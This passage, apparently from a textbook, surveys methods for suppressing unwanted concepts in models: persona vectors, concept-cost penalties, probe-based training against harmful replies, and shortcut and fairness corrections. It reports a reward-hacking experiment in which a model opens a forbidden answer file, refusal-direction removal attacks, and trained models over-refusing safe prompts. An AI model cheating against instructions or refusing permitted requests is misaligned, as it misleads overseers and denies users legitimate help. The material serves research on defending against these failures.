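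Persona vectors offer another way to stop a model from learning a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on examples with a personality trait and on examples without it. Software can create these examples from just a written description of the trait.

Engineers can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations to suppress the trait. They can also add it during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself. Suppose fitting the data requires the activation along the vector to rise from 0 to 2. If engineers add 2 throughout training, the model's own contribution can stay at 0. When they stop adding the vector, the trait is no stronger than before training.

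Fel and colleagues tried this on OLMo 3 with their sycophancy direction. It combined low sycophancy with high ability better than filtering did, but less well than the gradient × input penalty. Both this method and the penalty require a direction that represents the trait accurately, but neither requires finding the training examples that cause the trait.

### Opening a forbidden file

Reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, can be much easier to locate than sycophancy in preference data. The model cheats in its own attempts, and the reward reinforces the cheating.

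Fel and colleagues tested concept costs on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to read the numbers from a file and submit calculations. The prompt gave a range containing the target and included an instruction not to open a second file, which contained the target itself.

A correct answer on the nth attempt earned a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so solving the puzzle earned 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. Failure earned nothing. Opening the forbidden file made it easier to earn the full reward.

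With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, so it no longer solved the puzzle without opening the file.

The researchers used two kinds of direction to add a concept penalty. One was a probe trained on the original model's permitted and forbidden actions. The other was a difference of means between correct and cheating solutions to software tasks, so it used no Countdown examples.

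Each run's score was its highest value along the direction. The reward usually fell by 0.4 for each standard deviation the score was above the average for the run's group of 32, and rose at the same rate for scores below it. A successful first attempt therefore had its reward cut from 1 to 0.2 if it scored two standard deviations above average, or raised to 1.2 if it scored half a standard deviation below. The adjustment was smaller when the rewards in a group were nearly equal.

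Every version of the concept penalty almost eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the model then solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. This happened whether or not gradients passed through the score, and also when a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, calculated it. Using a random direction did not help, which is good evidence that the concept itself caused the improvement.

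These results are averages over three random seeds. Leaving out the runs that opened the file, without penalising them, worked in only one of three seeds.

The experiment was a useful test of the method, but a program could have detected this cheating by checking which files the model opened. The measure of honest solving was also narrow, because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt. A model could learn that pattern and find the target without opening the file, and the concept penalty did not prevent this shortcut.

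The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, without any training on chess. A forbidden file contained the best move.

| Training on Countdown | Opened the chess file | Solved without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Concept cost from the model being trained | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Concept cost from a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

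Both habits, opening the file and leaving it alone, carried over to chess. But the two tasks are similar, since both include an explicit instruction not to open a file that contains the answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence about different forms of cheating, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing what the user asked.

### Using a concept score to reduce harmful text

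In Countdown, the ordinary reward still encouraged the model to solve the puzzle. Some methods for reducing harmful text instead rely mainly on a concept score to judge replies, so training can more easily produce replies that score well but are not useful.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried an early version on Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model without alignment training. For each toxic comment from an online discussion, the model wrote five replies. A probe selected the replies with the lowest and highest toxicity scores, which became the chosen and rejected replies for DPO.

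The share of toxic replies to 100 new comments fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. Choosing the pairs with a text classifier lowered it to 11%, but the same classifier measured the results, which may have favored that method.

Wehner and Fritz also added a probe penalty while training the model to reproduce toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, the share was only slightly lower, at 35%. They used a single seed and warn that their results are noisy.

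A larger study found that the probe has to change as the model changes. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained two models that would answer harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation. The other was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the refusal direction had already been removed. Their method repeats these steps:

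1. The model writes replies to harmful and harmless prompts.
2. A probe, first trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies, gives each token a score z. Positive scores indicate harm.
3. Training reduces a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), with gradients passing through the score. A token with a score of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 1.5, and one with a score of −1 or less incurs none.
4. A second penalty discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts.
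5. The researchers update the probe using the changed model's activations.

Without the last step, the probe penalty fell to zero but the model remained harmful. The score on StrongREJECT, which grades harmful answers from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. With continual updates, the score fell much further.

However, the models rarely learned to refuse. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful prompts. In one example, the Llama model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other replies only appeared to help, and many were broken text, especially from Mistral. The probe penalty discouraged harmful replies without specifying what a good reply should look like.

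Libon and colleagues also tested an attack that removes a model's refusal direction. It raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the harmfulness of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. These models rarely refuse explicitly, so removing the refusal direction has little effect. The researchers did not design attacks specifically against their method, so the result does not show that the models are secure.

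Results on honesty were more encouraging because the replies stayed coherent. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether pressure leads a model to contradict its stated beliefs. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. In one example, the original model agreed to write an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, while the trained model challenged the claim.

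### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Fel and colleagues used the same two models to compare this method with a concept penalty in reinforcement learning. They calculated the difference of means between harmful and safe answers and used it with a frozen copy of the original model to score each new reply. The reward consisted only of this score and a term that kept the model close to its original behavior.

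One method penalised each token for the harm that followed it, discounted by distance, rather than for the total harm in the reply. This discouraged the words that led into a harmful answer. Short horizons worked best. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalty reaches back about ten tokens, while at 0.99 it reaches back about a hundred and can fall on an opening that had little to do with the harm.

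The table shows harmfulness on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without an opening that forces the model to start by agreeing. It also shows the share of safe prompts each model answered. The unseen safe prompts were not used to choose which version of the model to report.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a forced opening | Safe prompts answered | Unseen safe prompts answered |
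|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, concept cost | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, concept cost | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% |

The concept cost almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts. The problem was worse on the unseen prompts, where Mistral failed to answer one in three. The researchers had required the models to answer at least 80% of the first set of safe prompts, and Mistral only just did. The updated probe reduced harm less, but it might be a better compromise for many uses.

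The comparison used one seed per setting. The researchers also tried more combinations of settings for the concept cost than for the updated probe, which gave the concept cost more chances to produce a good result. Still, selected versions had harmfulness scores below 0.10 over a wide range of cost strengths, so the large reduction did not depend on one favorable setting.

The choice of direction also mattered. When the model was forced to begin by agreeing, harmfulness was 0.02 to 0.04 after training with loss terms based on the difference of means, and 0.31 to 0.44 with those based on probes. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for changing a model.

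Training for longer made the replies less useful. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01, but replies to harmful requests had become long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts, and Llama only 58%. The frozen copy prevented training from changing how the score was calculated, but the model could still produce poor text that scored well.

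The models in this comparison have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Fel and colleagues trained in their language experiments has 32 billion. These experiments provide no direct evidence about frontier models, the most capable systems in development. Frontier models may also be trained for much longer, which matters because reply quality declined with more training here.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

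Concept scores can also encourage something useful. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct hallucinations, or false claims in its own answers. Their system has three steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
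3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction, using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The training reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from resolving individual errors. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

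Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model while it was in use. The same monitoring and inserted corrections produced a reduction of roughly 31% in the original model, before any reinforcement learning. A developer who used the trained model without the probes should expect a reduction closer to 10%.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this simply by saying less. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking each response using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost $344,064.

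The main weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both supplied the labels for training the probes and judged the final answers. If it consistently labelled some false claims as true, the model could learn to make those claims and receive better scores for them. Prasad and colleagues checked Gemini's judgements by hand to reduce this risk. They also work at Goodfire, so their study does not independently confirm Fel and colleagues' results.

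## What correction costs in accuracy, and how it compares with simpler methods

Whether a correction costs accuracy depends on the data the model will meet. Suppose one classifier looks only at the background and another looks only at the bird, which it identifies correctly 90% of the time whatever the background. Their accuracy depends on how often the bird and the background match:

| Pictures where bird and background match | Background-only classifier | Bird-only classifier |
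|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

The background-only classifier also scores 0% on its worst groups in every row, while the other classifier scores 90%. Replacing it with the other classifier lowers accuracy by five points on test pictures that resemble the training set, but raises it by 40 points if birds appear equally often on either background.

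The same calculation applies to real corrections. When Dreyer and colleagues trained networks with a reliance penalty, accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points on ordinary pictures and rose by at least 10 points on pictures with the shortcut. Even with the largest loss and the smallest gain, the correction would raise overall accuracy if more than about 35% of pictures contained the shortcut. Correction can also do harm outside the task, as with the lower MMLU scores and refusals of safe prompts in the language-model experiments.

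### Losing accuracy when the shortcut adds no information

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the sound features are clean enough to predict the label alone and the removal doesn't damage them. Researchers already knew that noise in the sound features, or damage to them during removal, could explain a drop in accuracy.

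In their simplest example, two sound features determine the target exactly, and the spurious feature s is a different combination of the same two:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

The model trains on one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

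Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, because it has never seen z₂ vary. The sum of squares is 4. With s, it can fit the example more cheaply by putting a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of 2. But s contains z₂, so the prediction is really

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The model has acquired a weight of α on a feature it has no information about. The correct weight is 2, and removing s sets the weight to 0, leaving an error of 2. Removal therefore reduces the error from 4 to 2 if α is −2, but makes the model worse if α is 2 or any other value between 0 and 4.

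With a third feature, the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and train on a single example in which only z₁ is present. The model with s then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the model without it predicts 2z₁:

| Input (z₁, z₂, z₃) | True value | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

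The correction makes predictions worse for people who resemble the first input and better for people who resemble the second. Khani and Liang prove that the outcome depends on whether the shortcut s is related to the target in the same way in the directions that training covered and in those it did not. The effect therefore can't be predicted only from how often the shortcut and the label occur together. Even in a balanced dataset, where the shortcut is independent of the label, removing it can raise or lower the error.

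They found similar effects in small neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled examples. One network had to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. It also received a label saying whether the person was wearing earrings, which served as the spurious feature. The table shows accuracy with and without that label, and after a remedy called self-training:

| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it | Self-training |
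|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the earrings label from the network's input lowered average accuracy by one percentage point, but accuracy rose 26 points for one group and fell 11 for another. The removal also raised robust accuracy from 66.7% to 82.5%. Khani and Liang counted a prediction as robust only if it was correct whichever earrings label the network received.

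A test on Wikipedia comments shows that some of the apparent loss of accuracy can come from faulty labels. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral token before training a classifier to detect toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on those labelled toxic and rose by 19 on the others. But human raters had labelled phrases such as "username is gay" as toxic, so a classifier that stopped treating the word as a sign of toxicity lost accuracy when its predictions differed from those labels. Some other comments really were toxic, but only because of the group they mentioned.

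Self-training recovers part of the lost accuracy using unlabelled data. A model that uses the spurious feature, s, labels the extra examples, and a second model without s then trains on both the true and the predicted labels. In the linear case, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, because it learns to reconstruct s from the other features. This is useful if s may be missing or wrong in future, but it would be a poor remedy for discrimination, since every applicant would get the same decision as before, based on proxies for s. In the lipstick test, the networks did not follow the theory this closely, and self-training kept most of the improvement for people with earrings only.

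The loss of accuracy also shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer directions remain unseen. Khani and Liang showed this with pairs of handwritten digits, where the task was to identify the left digit, which the right digit usually matched. Their results are therefore most relevant to small datasets.

### Suppressing one shortcut among several

The same theory predicts that removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose one sound feature and two shortcuts all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are two-thirds on each. Removing one shortcut raises the weight on each remaining input to 1, so the model relies more on the other shortcut. In Khani and Liang's photographs, removing hair colour as an input lowered accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%, a small change in the predicted direction.

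In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier work assumed a single shortcut, whereas real photographs contain many cues, from backgrounds to textures. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which they could control several shortcuts precisely, and found that suppressing one could increase an image classifier's reliance on the others. They propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble to deal with several shortcuts at once.

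A correction that targets a named concept is vulnerable to this problem because it covers only the concepts someone has listed. Standard tests would often miss the damage. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that these tests check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, not whether it now uses sound features. For example, a Waterbirds network that stopped using the background and started using the sharpness of the pasted edges could still do well if those edges looked the same in the test pictures.

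### Fairness without reliance

Removing a model's reliance on a sensitive concept does not guarantee equal selection rates, as we saw with the flawless hiring screener. Error rates can differ too, because the same evidence may mean different things in different groups.

Suppose a disease raises the level of a substance in the blood by 4 units, from an average of 10 to 14 in women and from 12 to 16 in men. In every group, individual values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A test that ignores sex has to use a single cut-off:

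| Rule | Healthy women flagged | Sick women missed | Healthy men flagged | Sick men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 for everyone | 7% | 31% | 31% | 7% |
| 12 for women, 14 for men | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The single cut-off misses almost a third of the sick women. If the four groups are the same size, its overall error rate is also higher, at 19% instead of 16%. Doctors already use different thresholds for men and women in some tests, such as haemoglobin levels for anaemia.

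Using a patient's sex as an input is easiest to justify when it changes what the other evidence means, as it does here, and when that relationship also holds for the patients the model will be used for. It is harder to justify when sex only predicts who was diagnosed in the past. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, a model trained on their records can learn that women rarely have it, and would look accurate on those records while repeating the doctors' mistakes.

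Giving up accuracy does not reliably make a model fairer either. When Tong and colleagues used CLIP to recognise activities without further training, it was right 30.7% of the time and had a bias amplification of 7.1 points. Their best corrected bottleneck was more accurate (42.7%) and amplified bias less (6.3 points).

### Fairness at a new hospital

A correction can also make a model fair only for the patients engineers tuned it on. Suppose a second hospital uses the separate cut-offs from the blood test, but its equipment reads one unit higher for women. The test then flags 31% of healthy women and misses 7% of sick ones, while both error rates for men stay at 16%.

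*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using data that included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Corrections narrowed the gaps between demographic groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest in new settings. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in those settings.

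A model's encoding of demographic information is weak evidence that it discriminates now, but may help predict how it will behave when conditions change. This link is a pattern across models and does not show that erasing the information from a particular model would make it fairer.

Accuracy often declines at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, stayed above 85% in most external tests. The review calls for local testing before clinical use. A hospital would have to calculate both figures separately for women and men to catch the problem in the blood-test example.

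### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Two widely used corrections need no concept direction, only labels that show which group each training picture belongs to.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) concentrates training on the groups where the model does worst. It gives each group a weight, multiplies that weight by e^(η × the group's loss) after every step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η sets how quickly the weights change. With η at 0.1, if two groups start at 50% each and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1 for ten steps, their weights move to 27% and 73%.

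However, a large network can memorise a few rare pictures. Its training loss on that group then falls to zero, and Group DRO stops prioritising it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine the method with strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and stop training early. They also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. With C at 2, this adds 0.71 to the loss of a group of 8 pictures and 0.10 to that of a group of 392.

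Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the bird but gives too much weight to the background in its final layer. Engineers retrain only that layer, using a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. This is fast, but the rarest group limits the size of the set. If there are four groups and the rarest has eight pictures, the set can contain only 32. The pictures should also be ones the network has not trained on.

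Group DRO is hard to beat when group labels are plentiful. In the previous sections' four direct comparisons with concept-based methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, it had the higher worst-group accuracy in three and was one point behind in the fourth.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested a harder situation, in which the rare groups have almost no pictures. They compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods based on explanations: P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds altered pictures labelled by a teacher. They used five image tasks:

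- **Squares:** judge whether a small square is dark or bright. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile in CelebA photographs. The shortcut is how opaque an added watermark is.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. The shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer that has spread, using microscope images of tissue. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
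- **Follicles:** judge the maturity of ovarian follicles. The shortcut is their size.

Every task except Follicles has two constructed datasets of 1,000 pictures. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of pictures, which leaves two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed, so there is one rare group. Each rare group has eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The Follicles dataset has 1,507 pictures and a natural, less extreme correlation.

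The researchers trained one ResNet-18 network for each dataset, without pretraining, and applied every correction to that same network. Their main measure was the average of the accuracies on the four groups. The table gives this figure, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels received the true ones:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
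|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
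| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Explanation-based methods came first on eight of the nine datasets, with CFKD first on six. CFKD's lead over RR-ClArC is much smaller for worst-group accuracy. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not help, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why because the altered tissue images looked plausible to them.

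The design put the simpler methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had to reuse pictures from the original training set, which the networks had usually memorised, so there was almost no error left to learn from. It came second on Follicles, where each group had 93 retraining pictures and the original network got only 81.6% of the retraining pictures right. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair one that had already learned the shortcut.

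CFKD had the important advantage of a teacher network trained on data with equal numbers in every group, which stood in for a human expert. A hospital without such data would need a person to judge the altered pictures. With only one network per dataset, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The study is good evidence that explanation-based methods can help when counterexamples are very scarce, but it does not overturn Group DRO's better results on larger datasets.

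The methods also differ in how much computation they need. P-ClArC usually took a minute or two. Group DRO sometimes needed more than 1,000 passes through the data but never took more than two hours. CFKD required the most computation. Delzer and Bender also cite larger benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialised corrections, although those benchmarks did not include CFKD or RR-ClArC.

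### Finding the groups and choosing the settings

Every method in the comparison except CFKD requires labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. The labels were almost perfect for Squares, but the researchers could not get usable labels for four of the nine datasets. In one class of the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy marked 30 pictures as belonging to the rare group, but only six did. It sometimes found a pattern other than the shortcut, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the clusters by hand.

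Poor labels hurt RR-ClArC the most. Its average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric Smiling data. On Follicles, it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below its level with no correction.

Even with better clustering, a person would still have to supply outside information through group labels, paired pictures or a list of concepts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that two causal accounts can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

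Engineers also need counterexamples to choose a method's settings, and two validation pictures per rare group are far too few. A poor model that is right on 40% of pictures in the two rare groups has a 2.6% chance of getting all four validation pictures right. If an engineer tries 100 such models with independent errors, there is a 93% chance that at least one gets all four right. A good model that is right on 80% of pictures in these groups has a 59% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong.

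Delzer and Bender saw this happen. On Follicles, they used validation accuracy to choose a version of P-ClArC with a probe, which scored 76.6% on the test set. The same version with a signal vector would have scored 81.1%. On the symmetric Smiling data, correction with noisy SpRAy labels still produced a model that would have done about as well as the one chosen with true labels, but it ranked twelfth in validation and so was not chosen.

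This problem is worse for methods with many settings. For RR-ClArC, the researchers had to choose a layer, a type of direction, a form of penalty and a value of λ between 0.1 and 10 million, and small changes could alter the results drastically. Group DRO had one main setting to tune, which probably helps explain its steadier results.

If a rare group has no pictures, as in Fel and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, Group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot supply them. Engineers then have to generate the missing pictures, as CFKD does, or use a reliance penalty with a concept direction taken from separate paired pictures.
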